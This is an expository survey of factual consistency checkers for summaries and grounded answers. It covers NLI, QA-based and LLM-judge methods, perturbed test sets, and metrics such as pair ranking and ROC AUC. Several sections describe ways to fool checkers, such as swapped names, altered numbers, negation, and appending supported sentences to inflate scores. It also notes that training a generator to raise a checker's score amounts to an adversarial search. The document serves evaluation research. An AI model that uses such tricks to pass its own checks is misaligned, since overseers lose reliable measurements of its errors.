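# Adversarial perturbations and stress tests that fool factual consistency checkers

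## How a consistency checker scores a text and what it means to fool it

A factual consistency checker is a program that scores how well a source text supports a second text generated from it. Developers run checkers on summaries, chatbot answers drawn from retrieved documents, and any other text that should be consistent with a given source. Checkers are still needed even though language models have improved. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 summarization leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent.

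Suppose a source text reads: "The town council approved a new library on Monday. The library will cost $12 million. Builders start work in March." A faithful summary would be: "The council has approved a new library. The library will cost $12 million." If the summary gave the cost as "$21 million" instead, the source would no longer support it. A checker should give the faithful summary a high score and the altered one a low score.

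The two summaries differ only by a pair of transposed digits, and nearly every word in both comes from the source, so a method that relies on shared wording will score them about the same. Fooling a checker means giving it an input that exposes this kind of weakness and produces a wrong verdict or an undeserved score.

### Consistency and truth

A generated text is factually consistent if the source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is true. Suppose the reporter mistyped the cost, and the library will really cost $21 million. A checker should still pass the summary that says $12 million, because it matches the source, and fail the one that says $21 million, which is true but can't be derived from the source. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) likewise define a consistent summary as one that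 contains only statements the source entails, and they allow that the source itself may be wrong.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes a BBC article reporting that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The BBC's own one-sentence summary and a summary from a fine-tuned GPT model both place the election in 2016, which is correct but doesn't appear in the article.

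Researchers disagree about how much to penalize a summary for adding true information that its source article doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerating added background knowledge if it is true. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) counted any unsupported addition as an inconsistency, even if it was true. This stricter standard would penalize few true statements in Maynez and colleagues' own data, where over 90 percent of the material that 2020 summarizers added from outside the article was wrong. But the same study found that pretrained models, which contain more world knowledge, had the highest share of true additions, so the choice of standard probably matters more now.

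### From sentence pairs to one score

Many checkers rest on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. An NLI model takes a pair of texts and returns a probability for each of the three answers. Laban and colleagues turned such a model into a checker with a recipe that later systems reuse with small changes:

1. Split the source into chunks. A chunk can be a sentence, a pair of sentences or a longer passage.
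2. Split the generated text into claims, usually its sentences.
3. Run the NLI model on every pair of chunk and claim, and keep the probability of entailment.
4. For each claim, keep only the highest of these probabilities, which belongs to the chunk that supports the claim best.
5. Average the results over all claims.

For a text with m claims, this gives

score = (1/m) · Σⱼ maxᵢ P(entail | chunk i, claim j)

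Here is the calculation for the altered library summary, with illustrative probabilities:

| Claim | Chunk 1: approved on Monday | Chunk 2: will cost $12 million | Chunk 3: work starts in March | Best chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council has approved a new library | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The library will cost $21 million | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625. The checker correctly fails the summary if the pass mark is 0.7, but would pass it at 0.5. It would also pass the summary at 0.7 if the NLI model gave the false claim 0.46 instead of 0.30, even though 0.46 on its own would be a clear fail.

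One unsupported claim is enough to make a text inconsistent, which suggests scoring the text by its worst claim, here 0.30, rather than by the average. Laban and colleagues compared the two methods on their benchmark of six summarization datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts that the checker passes and the share of unsupported texts that it fails. Random guessing scores 50 percent. Scoring by the worst claim reached 68.8 percent, and averaging reached 72.1 percent. Averaging probably did better because NLI models make mistakes, and under a worst-claim rule one mistaken low probability is enough to fail a faithful summary. But averaging also lets well-supported claims make up for an unsupported one.

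An example from the same paper shows the advantage of the claim-by-claim method. The source has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of which is unsupported. The best-chunk probabilities are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence correctly raises the score to 0.985. When Laban and colleagues instead gave the NLI model the whole source and the whole summary at once, it returned a 0.91 probability of entailment, even though the summary still contained the unsupported sentence.

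How much it helps to split texts into single sentences depends on the NLI model. With a model trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, splitting raised balanced accuracy from 56.4 to 70.3 percent. A model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset built around contrasting pieces of evidence, scored 72.1 percent with or without splitting.

Splitting also has a drawback, which Kryściński and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier. A sentence can lose its meaning out of context, and a summary sentence often combines facts from several places in the source. If the second sentence of the library story read "It will cost $12 million", nothing in that chunk would identify "it", and a faithful claim about the library's cost could score badly. Bigger chunks ease this problem. A long source creates a different one, because every extra chunk is another chance for a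 stray high probability to become the maximum.

The recipe also drops the probabilities of contradiction and neutral and keeps only the probability of entailment, so a claim that contradicts the source and a claim about something the source never mentions both score low. This seems to do no harm when checking support. With their best NLI model, Laban and colleagues got 74.4 percent from entailment alone and 74.0 percent after adding the probability of contradiction.

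### The main families of checkers

FactCC, the checker that Kryściński and colleagues built, feeds the whole source and one claim to BERT, an early pretrained language model, which labels the claim consistent or inconsistent. To create artificial training data, the researchers took sentences from news articles as supported claims, paraphrased some of them, and made others inconsistent by swapping a name, a number or a pronoun or by inserting a "not". On 503 hand-labelled claims from real summarizers, FactCC reached a class-balanced accuracy of 74 percent, compared with under 52 percent for the same kind of model trained on MNLI. On Laban and colleagues' six datasets, it averaged only 62.8 percent, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to the artificial errors in its training data and to one type of summary.

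The simpler of SummaC's two versions uses the method described above. The other replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of a claim's probabilities, because a single outlier can determine the maximum. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1 to 74.4 percent.

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) keeps the maximum and the average but replaces the NLI model. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes the replacement as a RoBERTa language model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase detection. The model takes in the source in chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the generated text one sentence at a time.

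MiniCheck is a small model with 770 million parameters. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes how GPT-4 created its training data by writing, for each fact in a claim, two sentences that support the fact only when taken together, and then a document containing them all. Leaving one of the two sentences out of a new document makes the claim unsupported. A model trained on such pairs has to combine evidence across sentences and cannot rely on a general resemblance between claim and document. MiniCheck scores each claim separately, and a claim passes if it scores above 0.5 against at least one document. The model averaged 74.7 percent on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of human-labelled claims that the paper introduced. GPT-4 averaged 75.3 percent, but MiniCheck was more than 400 times cheaper.

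QuestEval (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) is a question-answering checker. It generates questions from the summary, has a model answer each one from the source, and compares the answers by the words they share. For the altered library summary, one question would be how much the library will cost. The summary gives "$21 million" and the source gives "$12 million". Because both contain "million", the wrong figure can still get half the full score. Scialom and colleagues note that equivalent answers can also score zero, as "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" do because they share no words. The full QuestEval score also rewards a summary for covering the important content of the source, so it does not measure consistency alone.

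*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share of them that a chosen knowledge source supports. The paper checks biographies against Wikipedia. It splits sentences into smaller units because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score is again an average, so a biography with one invented fact among thirty scores 0.97. Finer splitting does not clearly improve the individual verdicts. When the MiniCheck team tried it, GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and MiniCheck lost 1.4, and splitting took two to four times the computation.

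The last family is the LLM judge, a general language model that receives the source and the generated text in a prompt and has to rate or decide consistency. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark works this way on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. According to the *FACTS grounding paper*, it combines several judge models to reduce the bias of any one. A close relative appeared in 2026, when several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability and generate no text. Hobbs and Hinson report that these held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact in mid-November 2026. The best of them averaged 79.45 percent balanced accuracy over what are now eleven datasets, and Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which puts questions to three models and combines the answers, reached 79.51. (They sell the system, and the difference is far inside the margin of error.)

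### False acceptance, false rejection and score inflation

A checker commits a false acceptance when it passes an unsupported text. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the source mentions the Archduchess Marie Louise, who was 18 when Napoleon married her. AlignScore gives a claim with the right name a score of 0.991, and still gives it 0.965 when the name is changed to "Mari Louze". Wang and colleagues count the second score as a failure, though a lenient reader might take the new name for a typing error.

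A false rejection is the reverse error, in which the checker rejects a text that the source supports. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the source gives the elevation of the Blue Ridge Mountains as about 2,000 feet, and a matching claim scores 0.98. Removing the comma, so that the claim reads "2000 ft", lowers the score to 0.02.

Checkers still often reject supported claims and accept unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson report the two rates behind their headline figure. Averaged over the eleven datasets, their system accepts 82 percent of supported claims and rejects 77 percent of unsupported ones. One of the commercial decision models inside it, used alone, accepts 89 percent of supported claims but rejects only 67 percent of unsupported ones, so it wrongly accepts about a third of them. Some of these errors reflect a tradeoff, since catching more unsupported claims can mean rejecting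 more supported ones. On the test data, a rule in their system that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

Score inflation means that a change raises the score without correcting any error, whether or not the verdict changes. If a checker averages over claims, the simplest way to inflate its score is to add a sentence that the source supports, which raises the mean and leaves the false claim in place. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that for most of the six checkers they tested, appending sentences from the source could raise a faulty summary's score as much as correcting the fault did. Inflation matters when someone ranks texts or systems by score, but it is harmless if they only want to know whether one text passes by a wide margin.

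### Two relations that a test can check

Natural errors are awkward for studying these failures because someone has to decide the right verdict for each one. *FaithLens (2025)* cites a review that judged 9.1 percent of the examples from two datasets, LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, to be ambiguous and 6.6 percent to be mislabelled. A controlled edit avoids much of this problem. If an editor changes $12 million to $21 million in a faithful text, the new text is unfaithful, and no annotator has to judge it. The tester then only needs to compare the checker's scores for the two versions.

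A meaning-changing edit makes a supported text unsupported, so the score should fall. A meaning-preserving edit rewords the text but leaves its support intact, so the score should stay the same, within a small tolerance. *Judge Reliability Harness (2026)*, a toolkit for testing LLM judges, tests both whether a judge's decision flips when an edit changes the correct label and whether it stays the same when the text is paraphrased or reformatted.

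A checker can easily pass a test that uses only one of the relations for the wrong reason. If it gives every text 0.8, it passes a paraphrase test because its score never changes. A checker that searches the source for the exact wording of the claim will lower its score for every altered number, but also for every paraphrase.

Even with both relations in place, a drop in score is a weaker result than a correct verdict. AlignScore gave the "Mari Louze" claim a score about 0.026 lower than the original, so it ranked the faithful version above the unfaithful one. But the unfaithful claim would still be accepted at any sensible pass mark.

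Some researchers require more than a single drop in score. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) write five versions of an answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with errors throughout, and look for a score that drops at every step. In one example, the first step moves the adoption of the American Declaration of Independence from July to August, and in the last version the colonies are leaving Spanish rule. They compare the versions with a reference answer rather than a source document, but the relation is the same.

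A meaning-preserving edit should leave the score unchanged, but this holds only if the edit really preserves meaning. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses seven such edits, including synonym replacement, simplification, logically equivalent negation and further compression of the summary. Compression may not qualify, because a shorter summary that drops an unsupported claim deserves a higher score. Paraphrase can also change the meaning. One machine paraphrase that Kryściński and colleagues print as a meaning-preserving example turns "charges" against three officials into "allegations", so a slightly lower score would be defensible.

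### Stress tests and attacks

In a stress test, the tester fixes the edits in advance and applies the same ones to every checker. The result is a rate, such as the share of altered numbers that a checker misses, which can be compared across checkers. Most of the evidence on consistency checkers comes from tests of this type. Ramprasad and Wallace's attempts to game the scores are also stress tests because, although they targeted a specific weakness, they tested every checker with the same appended phrases.

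An attack searches for inputs that fool a particular target, using the target's responses to choose better inputs and keeping whatever works. *Hallucination-R1 (2026)* applies this approach to question-answering models rather than checkers. It trains a small language model to paraphrase questions that the target answers correctly. A paraphrase counts as a success only when a separate model confirms that it means the same as the original and the target now gets the answer wrong. The paper reports results for both one and five paraphrases per question.

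Stress tests and searches for inputs that fool a checker measure different things. If a checker misses 5 percent of the edits in a stress test, that estimates how often errors of that type get past it, provided they resemble the edits. It doesn't limit what a search could find, because a search needs only one input that works and doesn't sample typical ones. A successful search shows that a bad input exists but gives little idea of how often it would come up in ordinary use. Which result matters depends on where the texts come from. Summaries written without regard to the checker are closer to the stress test, while training a text generator to raise the checker's score amounts to a search, even if nobody intended one.

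## How perturbed test sets are built and scored

Stress-testing a checker requires many texts with known errors. Rule-based programs, people, or language models can produce them. These sources tend to produce different kinds of error, so a checker may do well on one test set and badly on another.

### Rules, people and language models

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, built a collection of 24 test sets called AdvFact entirely by rule. They started from 140 mistakes that FactCC had made on machine-written summaries and sorted them by cause. Nearly a third were faithful claims that FactCC rejected because they left out some detail from the source. Chen and colleagues then wrote rules to imitate four of the causes. Software first tags each word's part of speech and finds the names, dates and amounts, and the rules then make these edits:

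- They replace a verb or an adjective with its antonym, taken from the dictionary database WordNet.
- They exchange a number for another of the same type from the source, or reword a date without making it false ("in 2019" becomes "two years before 2021").
- They exchange a name for another name from the source, or shorten a person's full name.
- They delete a subordinate clause or a prepositional phrase, on the assumption that the source still supports a claim with less detail.

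Chen and colleagues applied the four rules to six sets of claims: sentences copied from the source, human-written reference summaries, and four existing collections of machine-written summaries.

Rules take little effort to apply, and anyone can rerun them. The antonym rule alone made 26,487 false claims from 11,490 source sentences. But a rule applies regardless of context. In one example, children are about to decorate eggs on the south lawn of the White House, and the antonym rule changes "White House" to "black house". A checker could reject that claim without comparing it with the source. Rules are also bad at paraphrase. Chen and colleagues left out even synonym replacement, because a near-synonym can introduce an error and make the correct label uncertain. They used the reference summaries as paraphrases instead, since 78 percent of the three-word sequences in them don't occur in the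 source.

Handwritten errors can be subtler. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) paid online workers to put a single error into the reference summary of a news article with the smallest possible edit, which produced 889 minimal pairs. For 693 of them, the workers had to make one of seven types of error. Six types are intrinsic and extrinsic versions of errors about a predicate (what happened), an entity (who or what was involved) or a circumstance (when, where or for how long). Intrinsic errors use wrong information from elsewhere in the article, while extrinsic errors use information from outside it. The seventh type is a coreference error, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. For the other 196 pairs, the workers could make any error they liked.

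One of the articles is about thieves who got into a London vault through an elevator shaft that several businesses share. A worker who had to make an extrinsic entity error changed "communal elevator shaft" to "communal staircase". A worker with a free choice changed "communal" to "private", which a checker can catch only by inferring that a shared shaft isn't private. Of the 12 scoring methods Ma and colleagues tried, nine scored the original above the "staircase" version, but only four scored it above the "private" one.

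Letting people edit freely produces a smaller test set, and they make some kinds of error more often than others. Of the 196 free edits, 90 changed an entity and only one was a coreference error, so a checker's overall result depends heavily on how it handles wrong entities.

Language models can cheaply write fluent errors about any subject. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) introduced SummEdits, a benchmark covering ten domains, including legal, financial and academic texts. A language model edits a faithful summary, and a person then decides whether each edited version is still consistent with the source, so the label doesn't depend on whether the model followed its instructions. *PrefixNLI* (2025) reuses these items to test whether a checker detects an error as soon as it appears in a sentence. To locate the error, it compares the edited summary with the original summary, removes the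 words they share at the beginning and end, and treats the rest as the unsupported part.

*SummExecEdit* (2024) also has language models write the edits, but it asks a checker to explain the error as well as detect it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at detection, with 73 percent accuracy. Claude 3 Opus had the best joint score for detection and explanation, at 0.49. Newer models would presumably do better on both, but the gap suggests that checkers reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. A test that records only verdicts would count these as successes.

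### Counting errors

With the items made, the tester has to decide what a good score would look like. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, proposed five conditions that any measure of factual consistency should meet:

1. **Boundedness.** A summary's score lies between the score of an unrelated summary and that of a fully factual one.
2. **Sensitivity.** The score follows the summary's level of factuality.
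3. **Robustness.** This holds for all types of error.
4. **Generality.** The other conditions hold in every domain.
5. **Human correlation.** The score agrees with human judgements of factuality.

To test how sensitive ten scoring methods are to errors, Gabriel and colleagues took 500 source texts and their reference summaries from each of three datasets: XSum (one-sentence summaries of BBC articles), CNN/DailyMail (longer news summaries) and SAMSum (summaries of chat conversations). A program then inserted up to one, two or three errors into each reference summary. It handled wrong entities separately from other errors, which included wrong pronouns, negated verbs and adjectives replaced by their antonyms. For each method, the researchers averaged the scores at each error level and correlated these averages with the number of errors. A sensitive method should have a correlation near −1.

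ROUGE-L came out at +1.00 on XSum's non-entity errors. It measures the longest sequence of words that the summary and its source share in the same order. The unedited summaries averaged 9.32, and the average rose to 9.42, 9.49 and 9.55 as the program added errors. An inserted "not" probably adds one more word that matches a long article. This finding is useful because developers often used ROUGE-L to evaluate summarizers, and its score can go up as a summary gets worse.

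These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each is computed from only three averages. Any three averages that rise at every step, however unevenly, have a correlation of at least 0.87 with the sequence 1, 2, 3. Even a correlation near 1 can come from a small effect. The rise from 9.42 to 9.55 is tiny compared with the gap between a reference summary (9.32) and an unrelated one (4.94).

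Averaging over hundreds of summaries also removes the variation between them that makes a single summary hard to judge. Gabriel and colleagues had people annotate the errors in 250 machine-written summaries from XSum and 250 from SAMSum, and for these they correlated individual scores rather than averages. The strongest correlation for any method was −0.17. FEQA, a question-answering checker, had a correlation of −1.00 on the XSum summaries with inserted errors and +0.04 on the machine-written ones. The difference must come partly from the change in the errors and partly from the switch to individual scores, but the design doesn't separate the two. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that a test with inserted errors is good for finding weak methods but can't replace annotated data.

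### Pair ranking and ROC AUC

Minimal pairs allow a more direct test. For each pair, the tester can ask whether the faithful version scored higher, and the share of pairs where it did is the pair-ranking rate. Ma and colleagues also calculated the ROC AUC, which compares every faithful summary with every unfaithful one, including those about other articles. The two measures give very different rankings. These are some of the results on the 693 pairs with a required error type, in percent:

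| Method | What the score depends on | Pair-ranking rate | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | How probable a language model finds the summary, given the source | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| CoCo | How much that probability changes without the relevant source text | 90.8 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| SummaC | NLI on pairs of sentences | 68.4 | 55.9 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 66.1 | 50.6 |
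| Q² | Questions and answers | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| FactCC | A classifier trained on artificial errors | 59.5 | 57.2 |

CoCo ranked more than 90 percent of the pairs correctly, yet its ROC AUC is only about six points above chance. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a checker gives these scores to two articles' summaries:

| Article | Faithful summary | Unfaithful summary |
|---|---|---|
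| A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The faithful version scores higher in both pairs, so the pair-ranking rate is 100 percent. The ROC AUC compares each faithful summary with each unfaithful one, which gives four comparisons. The faithful summary of A scores higher than both unfaithful ones. The faithful summary of B scores higher than the unfaithful summary of B but lower than that of A (0.40 versus 0.85). Three of the four comparisons are correct, so the AUC is 75 percent.

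With more articles it gets worse. Suppose there are n pairs, and the scores differ more from article to article than they do within a pair. Each faithful summary still beats its own partner, which gives n correct comparisons. Of the other n(n − 1) comparisons, half come out right, because the result depends only on which article scores higher in general. So

AUC = [n + n(n − 1)/2] / n² = 1/2 + 1/(2n)

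A checker that ranks every pair correctly can still have an AUC as low as 75 percent with two pairs, 55 percent with ten, and almost exactly 50 percent, which is chance level, with several hundred.

The right measure depends on how the scores are used. A developer who generates several summaries of the same article and wants to keep the most faithful one needs a high pair-ranking rate, and differences in scores between articles don't matter. If the developer instead blocks every summary below a fixed threshold, scores must be comparable across articles, and the AUC is the better guide. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 would pass both summaries of A and block both summaries of B, so half of the verdicts would be wrong.

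BARTScore's 91.9 percent may overstate even its ability to rank summaries. The model was trained on CNN/DailyMail summaries, and the faithful summary in each pair is an unedited one from that dataset. An online worker's edit might lower the score by making the wording less typical, whether or not it introduced an error. BUMP contains no meaning-preserving edits, so its results can't show how much of BARTScore's success comes from this effect.

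The 693 pairs also confirm that intrinsic errors, which are built from the source's own information, are harder to detect. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, ranked 77.7 percent of the pairs with an extrinsic error correctly but only 57.1 percent of those with an intrinsic one. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that human-written errors are harder to detect than summarizers' errors, citing AUCs of 70 to 84 percent for most methods on a comparable set of machine-written summaries. That is probably true in part, but the formula above suggests that BUMP's design also lowers the AUC, regardless of who wrote the errors, because every faithful summary has an almost identical unfaithful partner.

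Natural errors provide some evidence that near-copies of the source are a real weakness for checkers. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-examined five checkers on LLM-AggreFact and sorted the claims by how many of their two-word sequences occur in the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap.

### What one accuracy figure hides

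AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so a developer with a fixed threshold needs other measures too. Most leaderboards report balanced accuracy at one threshold, but Godbole and Jia show that two checkers with similar balanced accuracy can often flag different claims. GPT-4-turbo and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck averaged 76.2 and 77.4 percent, yet on 5 of the 14 datasets (Godbole and Jia split one of the original eleven into four), fewer than half of the claims that either checker flagged were flagged by both. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and rejected 53 percent of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse.

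This matters to anyone who uses a checker to measure how often a system makes things up. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo and a smaller MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2 points. Errors also accumulate over a long answer. GPT-4-turbo's worst misestimate of a system's error rate on this set was 12.9 points for single claims and 29.8 points for whole responses.

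Godbole and Jia could estimate systems' error rates more accurately by tuning the threshold on labelled examples from one system and applying it to the others. On a set of answers to search questions, choosing the threshold that gave the right error rate cut the average misestimate from 14.4 points to 3.4, but choosing the one with the best balanced accuracy raised it to 20.2. So a developer who needs trustworthy error rates should tune the threshold for them directly, rather than for balanced accuracy.

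### Checking the labels

Godbole and Jia acknowledge that all their results assume the human labels in LLM-AggreFact are right. That assumption is shaky. The previous section's figures for ambiguous and mislabelled examples come from *Verifying the Verifiers*. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. They picked out the cases where a model disagreed with the human label and three LLM judges approved of the model's reasoning. Annotators inspected the resulting 344 cases. The model was plainly wrong in only 68, the original label was wrong in 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous (for example, over whether "1000" faithfully renders "1000.3"). The counts of wrong labels and ambiguous cases are minimums, because nobody inspected the examples on which all four models agreed with the label.

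Corrections on this scale can change a ranking. With the original labels, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck came second of nine models. After Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, it came fifth, behind several larger models it had previously outranked.

Human labels may also be systematically lenient. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are supported, even though the usual definition requires all of them to be. They had five language models judge each sentence separately and looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which every model flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. An annotator reviewed 78 of the sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. The human labels correlated more strongly with the average of the sentence scores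 than with the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, but for only three of the five on the other two.

In Laban and colleagues' tests, averaging claim scores beat scoring by the worst claim. Mistakes by the NLI model may not be the only reason. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the annotators may have been averaging too, in which case checkers that were similarly lenient scored higher on the benchmark.

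Edited test sets avoid some of these problems, but an edit can also fail to do what its maker intended. The makers checked for this in very different ways:

| Test set | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AdvFact | Chen and colleagues had people examine 50 samples per rule | Correct labels for 90% of antonyms, 98% of numbers, 96% of names and 90% of deletions |
| BUMP | Ma and colleagues inspected every edit by hand | 16% of the edits with a required error type had the wrong type |
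| Graded answers | Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare a model's edits with an expert's on 20 questions | Ties in 85% of the comparisons, but little agreement between the evaluators |
| Long-document summaries | Mujahid and colleagues ran an NLI model on every sentence | Contradictions in 0.1–5.2% of sentences for six edits, and in 54–68% for negation |

AdvFact's check is the easiest to interpret. If 10 percent of the antonym edits leave a claim the source still supports, a perfect checker would seem to miss about 10 percent of them. But the samples are small. With 45 correct labels out of 50, the true rate of correct labels could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 percent, so a difference of a few points between two checkers on these sets means little. People also judged 16 percent of the antonym edits to be ungrammatical, so a checker may reject those for their grammar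 rather than because they are false. The antonym sets also contain only false claims, so a checker that rejects anything unfamiliar will score well on them.

BUMP's 16 percent is a milder problem because it concerns the type of error. One worker who was supposed to make an error of circumstance changed the value of seized drugs from $105 million to $250 million, but an amount counts as an entity. Ma and colleagues corrected such labels by hand.

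Another of their printed examples raises a more serious doubt. The article describes storms that "pummeled" the central United States and flooded roads around St Louis. In the reference summary, flash floods "hit" St Louis. In the supposedly unfaithful version, they "pummeled" it, which seems about equally well supported. The reference summary is not entirely faithful itself, because it reports more than two inches of rain in "less than half an hour" where the article has "half an hour".

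Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some reference summaries may contain errors, but point out that the edited version is always the less faithful of the two. The pair-ranking rate therefore remains valid if the edit really is an error, but the ROC AUC may not, because it treats every reference summary as faithful and compares it with the unfaithful summaries of other articles. In GO FIGURE, Gabriel and colleagues also assume that reference summaries are error-free, but they use XSum, which Ma and colleagues avoided because its reference summaries are so often unfaithful. A GO FIGURE summary with one inserted error might therefore contain a second error that was already in the reference.

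Test sets written by language models need the most checking but, apart from SummEdits, have had less of it than others. Gharsallah and colleagues asked whether a model's graded errors were as good as an expert's, and the many ties in the evaluators' comparisons suggest that they were. But a tie doesn't establish that either version contains the intended error. The evaluators had no instructions for handling an edit that left the main answer intact, and Gharsallah and colleagues print an example of such an edit. The evaluators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.113, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

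Mujahid and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the seven meaning-preserving edits, and no person checked the results. They used an NLI model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary, and it found few contradictions for six of the seven edits. But the summaries of scientific papers average 43 sentences, so even the 1 percent rate for paraphrases means roughly one flagged sentence in every two or three summaries.

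Using an NLI model for this purpose is also circular, because some of the checkers under test, such as SummaC, are built on the same kind of model. The MiniCheck version in the study was trained partly on ANLI, a collection of NLI examples also used to train the validating model. If GPT-4o accidentally changed a number and both the validating model and the checker missed it, the edit would pass validation, and the checker's unchanged score would count as robustness even though the checker had accepted an error. The validation also tests only for contradictions, so an invented detail that contradicts nothing would pass.

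The high rate for negation is the clearest warning that the edits may have changed the meaning. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations that cancel out, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". Mujahid and colleagues argue that a high rate is to be expected, because a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in the example they print, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewritten version says that they do not. MiniCheck's average score on the legal summaries fell from 0.84 to 0.40 after this edit. Part of that fall is probably the correct response to false summaries, but it can't be measured without a human check.

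## Small edits that make a claim false: names, numbers, antonyms and negation

The simplest way to make a faithful claim false is to change one word or name. Suppose the library story also says, "Mayor Ruth Adams backed the plan, and councillor Peter Long opposed it." The table lists four such edits and, for comparison, a faithful paraphrase. The overlap column shows how many of the claim's words also occur in the source sentence it is about.

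| Change | Claim | Overlap | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Peter Long backed the plan | 5 of 5 words | No |
| Altered number | The library will cost $21 million | 5 of 6 | No |
| Antonym | The town council rejected a new library on Monday | 8 of 9 | No |
| Inserted "not" | The library will not cost $12 million | 6 of 7 | No |
| Paraphrase | Construction begins in March | 2 of 4 | Yes |

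All four false claims look better supported than the true one when judged by word overlap alone. The claim with the swapped name is the extreme case, because every word in it also appears in the source sentence. Only the word order shows that someone else backed the plan.

An NLI model reads the source sentence and the claim as one sequence of tokens and computes its three probabilities from the whole sequence. The claim with the altered cost differs from the true claim only in having "21" in place of "12". To reject the altered claim, the model must give this one mismatch more weight than five exact matches. Its design allows this, but it has to learn to do so from its training examples.

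Summarizers also make similar errors on their own. Chen and colleagues' study of FactCC's mistakes includes a news report about a Japanese court that halted plans to restart two nuclear reactors. The machine-written summary said the court had ordered the restart, and FactCC accepted it. FactCC also accepted a summary saying that people increasingly use outdoor space for tending flowers, although the article said they use it for barbecues and hot tubs instead.

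### Two shortcuts from NLI training data

NLI researchers found the main causes in 2018 and 2019, using models that are now several generations old. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted a sample of 100 mistakes that a leading model made on MNLI by cause. The most common identifiable cause, at 29 percent, was word overlap. The model tended to answer "entailment" when two sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared few. In another 13 percent, a word like "no" or "not" led the model to wrongly answer "contradiction".

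Naik and colleagues then built a larger test for each cause and ran six models on them. These are the accuracies in percent, where random guessing scores 33:

| Test | Model with the best ordinary score | Range over all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 74.2 | 63.5–74.2 |
| One word replaced by its antonym | 15.1 | 6.3–36.4 |
| Altered or reworded numbers | 21.2 | 21.2–31.3 |
| "and true is true" added to the claim | 47.2 | 47.2–58.3 |
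| "and false is not true" added to the claim | 39.5 | 39.5–52.4 |

In the antonym test the right answer is always "contradiction", so scores far below chance mean that something pulled the models towards a different answer. Neither of the two added clauses changes the right answer. The odd clause "and true is true" lowered each model's score by between 10 and 27 points, and the version with "not" lowered it by another 3 to 10. That extra loss roughly measures the effect of the negation, though the word "false" may have contributed.

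McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for the origin of the overlap shortcut in the training data. They counted the MNLI pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The first sentence entails the second in 2,158 of these pairs and doesn't in 261, so a model that always answered "entailment" on them would be right 89 percent of the time. The exceptions do little to weaken the shortcut, because in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, and a model can handle those by learning a separate rule about negation.

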